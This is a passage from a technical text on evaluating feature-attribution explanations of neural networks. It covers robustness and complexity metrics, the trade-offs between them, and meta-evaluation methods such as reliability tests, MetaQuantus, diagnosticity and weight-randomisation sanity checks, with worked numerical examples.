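Better replacements reduce artefacts, but each still defines a missing feature in its own way. The classifier in the earlier example recognises trains entirely by their rails. If an evaluator replaces the rails in a photograph with black pixels, the test measures how the classifier responds to a train above a dark strip. Noisy linear imputation instead fills the strip with a smooth blend of the surrounding ground. A generative model trained on ordinary photographs might paint the rails back, because trains usually sit on rails, and the classifier's output would barely change. After ROAR's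 retraining, the new network could recognise the trains by their carriages, and accuracy would barely change either.

The rails would therefore look essential under the first two procedures and unimportant under the last two, even though the classifier is the same. An evaluator could instead use an image of the same scene without rails, as *FunnyBirds* does when it renders a bird without its beak. But someone would have to decide what the image should show under the train, and an ordinary photograph can't be re-rendered.

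## What do robustness and complexity metrics reward?

Robustness and complexity metrics largely avoid the need to choose a replacement for removed features. A robustness metric changes the input too slightly to remove any feature, and the usual complexity metrics are computed from the attribution alone, without running the model. As a result, neither kind tests whether an attribution is correct.

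### Measuring how far an explanation moves

LATEC's six robustness metrics each compare a(x), the attribution of an input x, with a(x′), the attribution of a slightly altered input x′. Lower scores are better. In the formulas, ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a list v.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the Local Lipschitz Estimate:

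Local Lipschitz Estimate = largest value of ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ near x

A score of 5 means that the attribution moves five times as far as the input in the worst case found nearby. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point, and that a user can apply it to similar inputs only if it does. They name no ideal value and use the score only to compare methods.

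Max-Sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

Max-Sensitivity = largest value of ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ over inputs x′ within a distance r of x

Continuity comes from a tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It keeps the division but searches the whole range of possible inputs for the worst pair, and it adds up the absolute changes in the attributions:

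Continuity = largest value of (sum of |a_j(x) − a_j(x′)| over all features j) / ‖x − x′‖

Metrics with the same name can have different formulas. *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) reports a "continuity" that is the distance between two heatmaps, with no division, so it is closer to Max-Sensitivity.

The function from the earlier sections, f = max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, gives the same output, 1.51, for the inputs (1.01, 1, 1) and (1, 1.01, 1), which are 0.014 apart. The table shows what each of the three metrics would record for this one pair.

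| Explanation | At (1.01, 1, 1) | At (1, 1.01, 1) | Max-Sensitivity | Local Lipschitz | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1.41 | 100 | 141 |
| Shapley values | (0.51, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.51, 0.5) | 0.014 | 1 | 1.4 |
| The same list for every input | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two inputs were ten times closer together, the gradient's two ratios would be ten times larger, and they would grow without limit as the inputs got closer still. The gradient's Max-Sensitivity would stay at 1.41. Yeh and colleagues prefer Max-Sensitivity for this reason, and because an evaluator can estimate it reliably by sampling inputs at random.

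The ratios are harder to estimate because they require a search for the worst x′. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search is more likely to miss the worst case, so it probably made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are. Even so, methods like these, which only query the model, were less stable in their experiments than gradient methods.

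### An explanation that never changes

The last row of the table is like the earlier method that marks the same central pixel in every image, and gets a perfect score on all three metrics. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation, which may be nonsense, gets the best possible score on Max-Sensitivity.

The gradient has the worst scores, but it describes the function correctly. At (1.01, 1, 1), a tiny increase in x1 raises the output and a tiny increase in x2 does nothing. At (1, 1.01, 1), the reverse is true. The slope changes abruptly between the two inputs, so an accurate description of it must too.

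This complicates the evidence that explanations are fragile. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's examples, a network gives a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 for the correct breed. They found an altered copy that people can hardly tell from the original. The network gives it a probability of 0.7307, but its gradient map is remarkably different. The map may be unreliable, or the network's slope may really differ between the two pictures. Nearly equal probabilities can't settle which, because the max function's slope differed between two inputs where its output was exactly equal.

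Measuring stability as agreement between repeated runs has the same limitation. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study methods whose random sampling makes their numbers differ slightly from run to run. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. They then scored how much the attributions of features next to each other in the ranking overlapped across the runs, from 0 to 1, where 1 means no overlap. On two of the datasets, SHAP scored 1 throughout the ranking because its numbers were practically identical in every run. A program that printed the same list of distinct numbers each time would also score 1. Conti and colleagues offer their measure as a complement to other criteria and do not claim that it identifies the best method.

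### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies. They trained a small network on two-dimensional points and moved some of the points slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but some of the moved points gave the network internal values far from those of the original point and close to those of the other class. The Local Lipschitz Estimate doesn't account for these internal changes, because it divides the change in the explanation only by the distance between inputs.

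Their three metrics share a numerator, the relative change in the attributions:

D = ‖(a(x) − a(x′)) / a(x)‖, dividing feature by feature

They differ in the denominator:

Relative Input Stability = largest value of D / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

Relative Representation Stability = largest value of D / ‖(L(x) − L(x′)) / L(x)‖

Relative Output Stability = largest value of D / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

L(x) is the list of values in one of the network's internal layers, and h(x) is the list of class scores. All three metrics use only altered inputs that keep the predicted class, and replace any denominator too close to zero with a small constant. A high score means an unstable explanation, despite the word "stability".

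Suppose a credit model relies mainly on income for applicants under 25 and mainly on repayment record for older ones. For two otherwise similar applicants on either side of that age, the attributions for income and record change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). The income attribution falls by 75% and the record attribution rises by 300%, so D is about 3.1. If the relative change in the model's internal values is only 0.1, the representation score is 31. If the model switches to different internal units and the relative change is 2, the score is 1.5. The metric therefore penalizes a large change in the explanation less when the model's internal values also change a lot.

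The correction penalizes an explanation that changes more than the model, but not one that changes less. For the constant list, D is 0, so it gets a perfect score on all three metrics even where the credit model switches from relying on income to relying on repayment record.

The correction also does little to help choose between explanation methods. For any pair of inputs, the denominator depends on the inputs and the model but not on the explanation, so it divides every method's D by the same number. The three relative metrics can rank methods differently only because the denominators vary from one altered input to another. In the image results that Klein and colleagues report for LATEC, no method's rank differs by more than one place across the three, which suggests that this variation matters very little in practice. An evaluator who treats them as three separate measures of robustness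 is therefore counting nearly the same measure three times.

Agarwal and colleagues sensibly used relative changes because different methods produce numbers of very different sizes. But a relative change can be very large when the original attribution is close to zero. Suppose one map changes from (5, 0.01) to (5.1, 0.03) and another from (5, 5) to (5.5, 5.5). The first map changes less in absolute terms (0.10 compared with 0.71) but far more in relative terms (2.0 compared with 0.14), almost entirely because of a feature that was unimportant in the original map.

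Maps with many near-zero values should therefore score worse under the relative metrics. LATEC's image results fit this. The five methods with the least complex maps took five of the first six places under both the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity, but places 11 to 15 under all three relative metrics. Near-zero attributions may not be the only cause, but whether a metric measures absolute or relative change clearly affects these rankings more than what it divides by.

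### Robustness from smoothing

An explanation method's robustness score depends partly on the model, so the same method can look robust on one network and fragile on another. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows in theory and in experiments that explanations tend to be more robust when the model's output changes smoothly around an input.

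It also depends on settings. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change as the input changes:

limit = (largest gradient of the model) / 2σ

Here σ is the spread of the noise that SmoothGrad adds to its copies of the input. Doubling σ halves the limit for any model, so a user can guarantee a more robust map by averaging over a wider area. As σ grows, the limit approaches zero and the map approaches a constant.

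Moderate smoothing can still be worthwhile. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that it reduced Vanilla Gradient's Max-Sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They proved that smoothing can lower infidelity when the explanation fluctuates much more than the model's output, because averaging then removes fluctuations that are absent from the output. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved the sensitivity of a gradient-based map but lowered its infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24.

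*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that the tension is between fidelity at a point and fidelity averaged over its surroundings, rather than strictly between stability and fidelity. At (1.01, 1, 1), the max function's gradient is (1, 0, 0.5), which is exact for very small changes. Averaging over a neighbourhood much wider than 0.01 gives roughly (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for very small changes but better on average at predicting the effect of larger random ones.

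Smoothing has had mixed results in practice. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that it can drastically reduce faithfulness. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on three tabular datasets, SmoothGrad was the most stable of seven methods by the representation and output metrics. When Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad to methods in LATEC, robustness did not improve substantially, but the maps became notably less complex.

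### Counting pixels without regard to position

The first of LATEC's three complexity metrics, Sparseness, is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to the absolute values of attributions. Sort the d absolute values from smallest to largest and call the k-th one v_k:

Sparseness = [sum of (2k − d − 1)·v_k over k = 1, …, d] / [d · (sum of all v_k)]

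The score is 0 if every feature has the same attribution value and close to 1 if a single feature has all the attribution, so a higher score means a simpler map.

Complexity, in the narrow sense of the metric with that name, is entropy. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines it using each feature's share of the total, p_j = |a_j| / (sum of all |a|):

Complexity = −(sum of p_j · ln p_j over all features j)

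The entropy-based complexity score is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and ln d if all d features have equal shares, so a low score means a simple map.

Effective Complexity, in its plainest form, counts the features whose attribution exceeds a threshold t:

Effective Complexity = number of features j with |a_j| > t

Nguyen and Martínez originally defined the metric as the smallest number of features that keeps the model's expected loss within a tolerance. Their version uses the model, so it partly tests whether the selected features are enough. The threshold count doesn't use the model, and it also depends on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 may put most of them below the threshold, but it leaves the Gini index and entropy unchanged.

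Now take a picture of 10 by 10 pixels and give some pixels an attribution of 1 and the rest 0.

| Highlighted pixels | Sparseness (higher is simpler) | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Threshold count (lower is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, forming a square | 0.96 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 4 |
| Four, scattered over the picture | 0.96 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 4 |
| Nine, forming a compact patch | 0.91 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 9 |

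None of the metrics distinguishes the square from the scattered dots. They all score the patch as more complex than the dots, although a reader would probably see the patch as one object and the dots as four.

In LATEC's results, the complexity metrics ranked class activation maps and attention maps as significantly more complex than other maps. But when Klein and colleagues compared the rankings with the maps themselves, these maps looked more localised and less noisy to them. They attribute the mismatch to the metrics treating every pixel, voxel or point independently. LRP does well on such metrics because it tends to pick out a few individual pixels. The three complexity metrics agreed closely with one another, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they all ignore position.

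Larger images make the effect worse. These metrics were first presented on small images, such as handwritten digits, and Klein and colleagues suspect that they do not carry over to larger ones. For example, if the network's last grid has 7 by 7 cells, fitting a Grad-CAM map to an image of 224 by 224 pixels turns each cell into a block of 32 by 32. A map with one highlighted cell has an entropy of 0 on the grid. Enlarging it adds no information, but the map now has 1,024 highlighted pixels and an entropy of about 6.9, out of a possible 10.8, even if no blending blurs the edges.

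Klein and colleagues recommend either developing new metrics or going back to careful user studies. Their impression of which maps look simpler comes from inspecting them, and they call the matter debatable.

### Larger units

A partial remedy is to measure complexity over units larger than pixels. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) evaluate explanations of models that read scanned documents. They point out that methods such as Occlusion work on groups of features and so get lower complexity scores than gradient methods, which score every feature separately. To compare the methods fairly, they sum the attributions within each word and each image patch before computing any metric.

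Grouping pixels would reverse the result for the small picture. Suppose an evaluator divides the 100 pixels into four blocks of 5 by 5 and adds up the attributions in each block. Four dots in four different blocks still have an entropy of 1.39, but a patch of nine pixels inside one block now has an entropy of 0.

The score then depends on where the grid lines fall. If the same patch lies across the centre of the picture, its nine pixels split 4, 2, 2 and 1 between the blocks, and its entropy rises to 1.27. Positive and negative attributions in a block also cancel when added, so a noisy map may score as simpler than it looks. The score still doesn't depend on where the blocks are, so four neighbouring blocks score the same as four distant ones.

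A metric could instead count connected regions, which would give 1 for the square, 4 for the dots and 1 for the patch. But it would also give 1 to a map that highlights the whole picture. Any such formula needs evidence about what people find easy to read. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) collected five human judgements for each of 1,050 explanations. Those judgements concern the quality of an explanation, so they do not show whether people find low-entropy maps easier to read.

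### What one criterion is worth in terms of another

Robustness and simplicity can conflict with accuracy because models are not always smooth or simple. If a model's output is the average brightness of 100 pixels, an accurate explanation of an evenly lit picture gives every pixel the same attribution, which produces the highest possible entropy. An explanation that highlighted a single pixel would be simpler but wrong. If a model switches abruptly from relying on one feature to relying on another, an accurate explanation has to switch too, which makes it less robust.

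LATEC has examples of such conflicts. Expected Gradients did best of all methods on robustness for images and worst on complexity. LRP did best on complexity, but Klein and colleagues observe that it tends to leave out important features, which lowers its faithfulness. They add that the small set of features it selects can change quickly, which lowers its robustness.

To pick a single winner, an evaluator has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. For example, an evaluator might compare two attributions of the max function at (1, 1, 1) on entropy and on infidelity with all three features removed. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

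| Attribution | Infidelity | Entropy | Sum | Sum with infidelity doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Removal (0, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Removal ranks higher if the evaluator adds the scores, and the Shapley values rank higher if infidelity counts double. No experiment on the model could show which weighting is correct, since that depends on how much a reader should value simplicity over accuracy. Even the plain sum implies a weighting that nobody chose deliberately. Measuring entropy in bits instead of with natural logarithms would raise it to 1.58 for the Shapley values, giving complexity 44% more weight.

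Putting the scores on a common scale doesn't avoid the choice of how to weigh the criteria against each other. If the evaluator rescales each metric so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the relative weights depend on which methods are compared, and adding one very bad method would change them. Averaging ranks treats a one-place difference in faithfulness as equal to a one-place difference in complexity. The evaluator can avoid weighing the criteria only when one explanation is at least as good as the other on all of them.

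Stradiotti and colleagues study systems that withhold a prediction when its explanation is poor. In their benchmark tests, an explanation counts as high-quality only if it passes separate checks for faithfulness, stability and plausibility, so excellent stability can't compensate for poor faithfulness. This rule still involves value judgements, since someone had to choose the three qualities and decide that the 10% least faithful and the 10% least stable explanations would fail. But readers can see and dispute those choices more easily than with a weighted sum.

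The right balance also depends on the purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise for some pictures but not for others. A developer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise, even though the explanation will then vary from picture to picture. A scientist using it to learn about the objects in the pictures needs to see the features that matter consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the scientist may need an explanation that is more robust than the model.

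## How can a metric itself be tested?

Weighing faithfulness against complexity makes sense only if the metrics measure those qualities. When two faithfulness metrics rank the same methods in opposite orders, an evaluator has reason to doubt that both measure faithfulness. Testing evaluation metrics is called *meta-evaluation*. Much of it borrows from psychological testing, where nobody can observe intelligence directly to check a test score against it. Psychologists call a test *reliable* if it gives consistent results under similar conditions, and *valid* if it measures what they want to measure.

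A metric can be perfectly reliable and have no validity. If an evaluator scored explanation methods by the number of letters in their names, Integrated Gradients would beat LIME on every image in every repeat of the test, but the scores wouldn't measure faithfulness. Still, a reliability test needs no ground truth, and researchers hope it can at least rule out metrics too erratic to be valid.

### Pictures as examiners

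A reliable metric should rank explanation methods similarly from one image to the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2019) compares this to several examiners giving one patient the same set of tests and getting similar results. The images are the examiners, the network is the patient, and the explanation methods are the tests.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and used all 10,000 test pictures. They used four explanation methods: a gradient map, Gradient×Input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP). They also included an edge detector, which ignores the network. One metric was the single-pixel version of Faithfulness Estimate. Another was Region Perturbation with single pixels instead of blocks, in both removal orders and with two kinds of replacement colour.

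They measured agreement between pictures with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a metric ranks method A above method B on 80% of pictures. The probability that A's rank differs between two random pictures is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, compared with 0.5 if the ranks were random. This gives α = 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. Researchers often regard a value below 0.65 as unreliable. To reach 0.65, the metric would have to rank A above B on about 90% of pictures.

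The table gives the values that Tomsett and colleagues found. For Region Perturbation, they come from removing 100 of the 1,024 pixels.

| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Region Perturbation, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
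| Region Perturbation, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

None of the values is close to 0.65. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a method's average score over a dataset does not reliably predict its score on the next image.

Low agreement across pictures does not prove that a metric is wrong, because each picture has its own explanations. If SHAP explained this network well on frogs and badly on trucks, even a perfect metric would rank it differently on the two, and α would be low. The value of α also depends on which methods are compared. In one case, adding the edge detector raised α from 0.37 to 0.48 without any change to the metric, because a method that usually ranks near the bottom is easy to rank consistently.

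Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the methods' scores rise and fall together from picture to picture. Without the edge detector, the average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67 for Region Perturbation with the most important pixels removed first, and between 0.13 and 0.18 for Faithfulness Estimate. A high correlation isn't necessarily good. If the classifier's output drops sharply on some pictures no matter which pixels the evaluator removes, every method will score well on them, and the correlation will mostly reflect the classifier.

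The remaining test checks whether, for a given explanation method, the pictures that score well on one faithfulness metric also score well on another. The correlation between Faithfulness Estimate and Region Perturbation was 0.34 for the gradient map and 0.00 for SHAP. Versions of Region Perturbation that differed only in replacement colour had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave scores with a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP. This may indicate disagreement, because a large fall in output is good in the first order but bad in the second. If the correlation uses the raw scores, SHAP tended to look best in one order on the pictures where it looked worst in the other.

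The edge detector provided stronger evidence against one of the metrics. When the least important pixels were removed first, it and deep Taylor decomposition got the best scores. But an edge detector draws the same map for every network, so it can describe a particular one only by luck. It probably scored well because it gives low values to large areas of even colour, and filling these with the mean colour removes little that the classifier needs. The evaluators could recognise this failure of validity without ground truth because they knew how the edge detector works.

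All these results come from one network. Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such metrics can be unreliable and advise users to repeat the tests on their own models and data.

Some metrics do much better on the same tests. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, joined four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, with two photographs from the class being explained and two from other classes. They assumed that evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs of that class. Two of their seven metrics are:

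Precision = positive attribution on the target photographs / all positive attribution

Specificity = negative attribution on the other photographs / all attribution on the other photographs, ignoring signs

If a map puts 60 units of positive attribution on the target photographs, and 20 positive and 15 negative units on the others, its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its specificity is 15/35 = 0.43.

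For a ResNet50 network, α for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes. For the smaller VGG11 network, it stayed below 0.6. A metric's reliability therefore depends partly on the model and the data. On mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, the scores of some methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, correlated almost perfectly with each other. Fresz and colleagues suggest that these methods fail together on such mosaics.

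They also point out that a method could easily get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel, which would tell the user almost nothing. If that pixel always lay in a target photograph, the method would also come first on every mosaic. This consistency would tend to increase α, so a reliability test can't detect the flaw.

### Disturbing the picture or the network

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader test called MetaQuantus. Under this test, a metric's scores should stay the same when a disturbance is too small to affect the prediction, and get worse when it is large enough to change the prediction.

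The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute explanations with several methods and score them with the metric.
2. Add very slight noise to the picture or to the network's weights, check that the predicted class stays the same, and compute new explanations and new scores. Repeat this several times.
3. Do the same with noise strong enough to change the predicted class, but keep explaining the original class.
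4. Compare the scores before and after, using four quantities between 0 and 1.

Meta-consistency is the plain average of four measures, two taken after slight noise and two after strong noise. After slight noise, *score stability* is the average p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether two sets of paired scores differ systematically, and *rank stability* is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank. After strong noise, *score reaction* is 1 minus the average p-value, and *rank reaction* is the share of scores that get worse. A meta-consistency of 1 is meant to be ideal.

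The table gives results for six of the ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested on ImageNet, averaged over noise in the picture and in the weights. The Pointing Game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a mask of the object. The randomisation test scores a method by how much scrambling the network's weights changes the method's maps.

| Metric | Score stability | Rank stability | Score reaction | Rank reaction | Summary |
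|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Randomisation test | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing Game | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Faithfulness Correlation has the worst summary score, and its rank stability of 0.34 is no better than chance. The ImageNet test ranked only three explanation methods, and randomly shuffling three methods would leave a third of them in the same rank on average. The slight noise may not be the cause of the low stability, since this metric also samples new sets of pixels each time it runs. Running it twice on the undisturbed picture would separate the two causes. Pixel Flipping, whose ranking of Occlusion in LATEC differs from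 Faithfulness Correlation's by 14 places, was much more consistent.

The Pointing Game hardly reacted to strong noise. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the size of the masks. If the object fills most of the picture, the highest attribution usually lands on it even when the explanation is nonsense. The metrics that use masks did better on a dataset with smaller objects. These metrics also behaved similarly on a ResNet and two transformers, which suggests that some of their weaknesses do not depend on the type of network.

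Across the datasets, robustness metrics and randomisation tests had the highest average scores, but this doesn't make them more useful. Max-Sensitivity outscored Faithfulness Correlation, even though a method that gave the same explanation for every input would get a perfect Max-Sensitivity result. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid, and advise against dropping faithfulness metrics for scoring lower.

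The summary score also has problems. When noise has no systematic effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average is about 0.5. Four of the six metrics in the table have a score stability near 0.5, which may be the best a metric with some random variation can achieve. The ranks under entropy never changed, but its score stability was only 0.20. A shift in the scores can be consistent enough to produce a low p-value but too small to affect any ranking. Testing more pictures would lower the p-value further.

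The expectation about strong noise is also doubtful when the noise is in the weights, because an explanation of a ruined network can still be faithful to that network. Take the earlier two-pixel model, f = x1 − x2, at the input (4, 3), where the output is 1. Its gradient, (1, −1), predicts the effect of any change to the pixels exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Now suppose the noise changes the model to f = −2·x1 + x2. The output becomes −5, which flips the class, and the gradient becomes (−2, 1). This gradient is exact for the new model, so infidelity correctly stays at 0. But MetaQuantus would give infidelity no credit for either kind of reaction, just as it would give none to a metric that returned 0 for everything.

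### Explanations that ought to lose

An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by comparing two explanations of the same model, one of which is almost certainly worse. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used random numbers as the worse explanation. They define the *diagnosticity* of a metric as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful explanation of a pair:

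Diagnosticity = P(the metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

They tested six faithfulness metrics on three text datasets (two of film reviews and one of news) and two types of network. For each combination, they built 8,000 pairs of explanations. One in each pair came from LIME, word omission, gradients or Integrated Gradients, and the other assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every word. The table gives the averages over the three datasets.

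| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (correlation as words are added) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between importance and output | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric scores far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, mostly because ties count as failures. Removing one word seldom changes the model's decision, so both explanations usually get a 0. If such a metric favored the real explanation in 8 pairs out of 100, favored the random one in 1, and tied in the other 91, its diagnosticity would be 8%, even though it was right in eight of the nine pairs it decided. It would seldom mislead, but it would still be of little use for comparing individual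 explanations because it would usually score them the same.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, partly because they require less computation. Each needs about five runs of the network per text, while the two correlation metrics need one run per word, or about 193 on the longer film reviews. But even comprehensiveness did not rank the real explanation first in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these rankings may be correct, because an explanation method can do worse than chance on a particular text.

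Chan and colleagues allow for this. If a share ε of the supposedly better explanations are not better, the measured diagnosticity differs from the true value by at most ε. They argue that ε should be small because the explanation methods use the model and the random numbers do not, but they have no independent way to measure it. Their choice of methods may also favor some metrics. For example, word omission scores a word by how much the output falls without it, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

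When explanations are written in sentences, random text would be too obviously bad to serve as the worse explanation in a test. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits what a language model treats as fact. For example, one copy of the model might be edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should therefore be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

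One study tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. The most dependable metric rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the prediction changes. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, but only five of those results were statistically significant. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, no metric scored significantly above 0.5.

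Ties account for the lowest scores here too. On the fact-checking task, a metric that replaces the written reasoning with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded how much the model's confidence changed. The results also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the supposedly faithful sentence was less surprising to each edited model than the unfaithful one. On a task about capital cities, this was true less than half of the time, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts. On that task, the metric CC-SHAP scored 0.318 with one model and 0.939 with the other when applied to written reasoning. We can learn little about CC-SHAP from these scores if the supposedly faithful sentences were not faithful.

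### Scrambling the weights

An explanation made of random numbers is bad by construction. An evaluator can also test whether an explanation method uses what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the model-parameter randomisation test for this purpose. The evaluator replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and compares the new saliency maps with the originals. If the maps hardly change, the method can't be much help in finding faults in the trained network. In a companion test, the evaluator trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

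The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the 2018 tests found guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM to be insensitive to the weights and the training data. Guided backpropagation is a version of Vanilla Gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The review adds that such methods do very well on other metrics. If the randomisation result is right, it counts against those metrics as well as the methods.

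*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later challenged this result, finding that the outcome depends on the pictures used. A linear model shows how this can happen. For f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, Gradient×Input gives the attribution (w1·x1, w2·x2). If x1 is a white pixel on an object (value 1) and x2 is a black background pixel (value 0), the attribution is (w1, 0). After the evaluator takes absolute values and rescales them, the map is (1, 0) for the trained model and for nearly every random one. Gradient×Input would therefore fail the test, even though its attribution is exactly right for a black baseline.

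The 2021 paper's remedy was to design tasks in which a correct map has to change. Each picture contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to recognise the digit while another learned to recognise the shape. A good method should highlight a different object for each network, and its maps should also differ from those for a random network. Vanilla Gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, so this version of the test does not favour either. It also needs a planted feature, so evaluators can no longer apply the test to an arbitrary trained network.

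MetaQuantus gave the original randomisation test one of its highest scores, 0.70, although Hedström and colleagues cite several groups that had found confounding factors in it. The test can give consistent results and still reject a correct explanation.

Researchers still use the original version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new image classifier, found that its saliency maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the maps show which parts of an image the model uses. A large change is not enough to show that. A program could add up all the weights, use the total to seed a random number generator, and draw a map of random dots. New weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass the test with worthless maps.

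### Do better scores help people?

A metric could validly measure faithfulness and still fail to identify the explanations that help people find a model's errors or predict its outputs. To test this, researchers would score several explanation methods with the metric, randomly assign each participant to see maps from one method, and measure how well each group performs these tasks. If the metric is a useful guide, the groups with better-scoring maps should perform better.

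The experiment with dog-breed classifiers only partly answers this question. SmoothGrad maps lowered participants' ratings of the defective classifiers, but this result for one method doesn't establish that maps with better scores have a larger effect. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on two metrics in Agarwal and colleagues' tests on tabular data, yet its maps did not lead participants to reject the defective models. Because the two studies used different data and models, this is at most a hint that stability is a poor guide to usefulness.

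Asking people which explanations they find helpful would not settle the matter. Fresz and colleagues note that many researchers treat user studies as the gold standard, but that participants tend to overestimate how well they understand a model. The crowd workers who compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM also judged the less faithful maps to be more focused on the object. Researchers therefore need to measure performance. *Simulatability* is one such measure:

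Simulatability = accuracy in predicting the model's output with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people correctly predict a classifier's answer for 70% of pictures without maps and 78% with them, simulatability is the difference, 0.08. A second model can replace the people, which makes simulatability cheaper to measure.

Zaman and Srivastava tested simulatability among other metrics, and its diagnosticity never exceeded 0.077. This is unsurprising given the design of their test. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" both tell the reader that the model will answer no, so they are equally good for predicting the answer, although only one gives the model's reason. An explanation can therefore help people predict an output without being faithful. A faithful attribution spread over thousands of pixels, meanwhile, may be too complicated for anyone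 to use. Someone choosing an explanation method for a hospital needs evidence about the task doctors will perform, which neither a good faithfulness score nor a high diagnosticity provides.

### Rejecting a metric and certifying one

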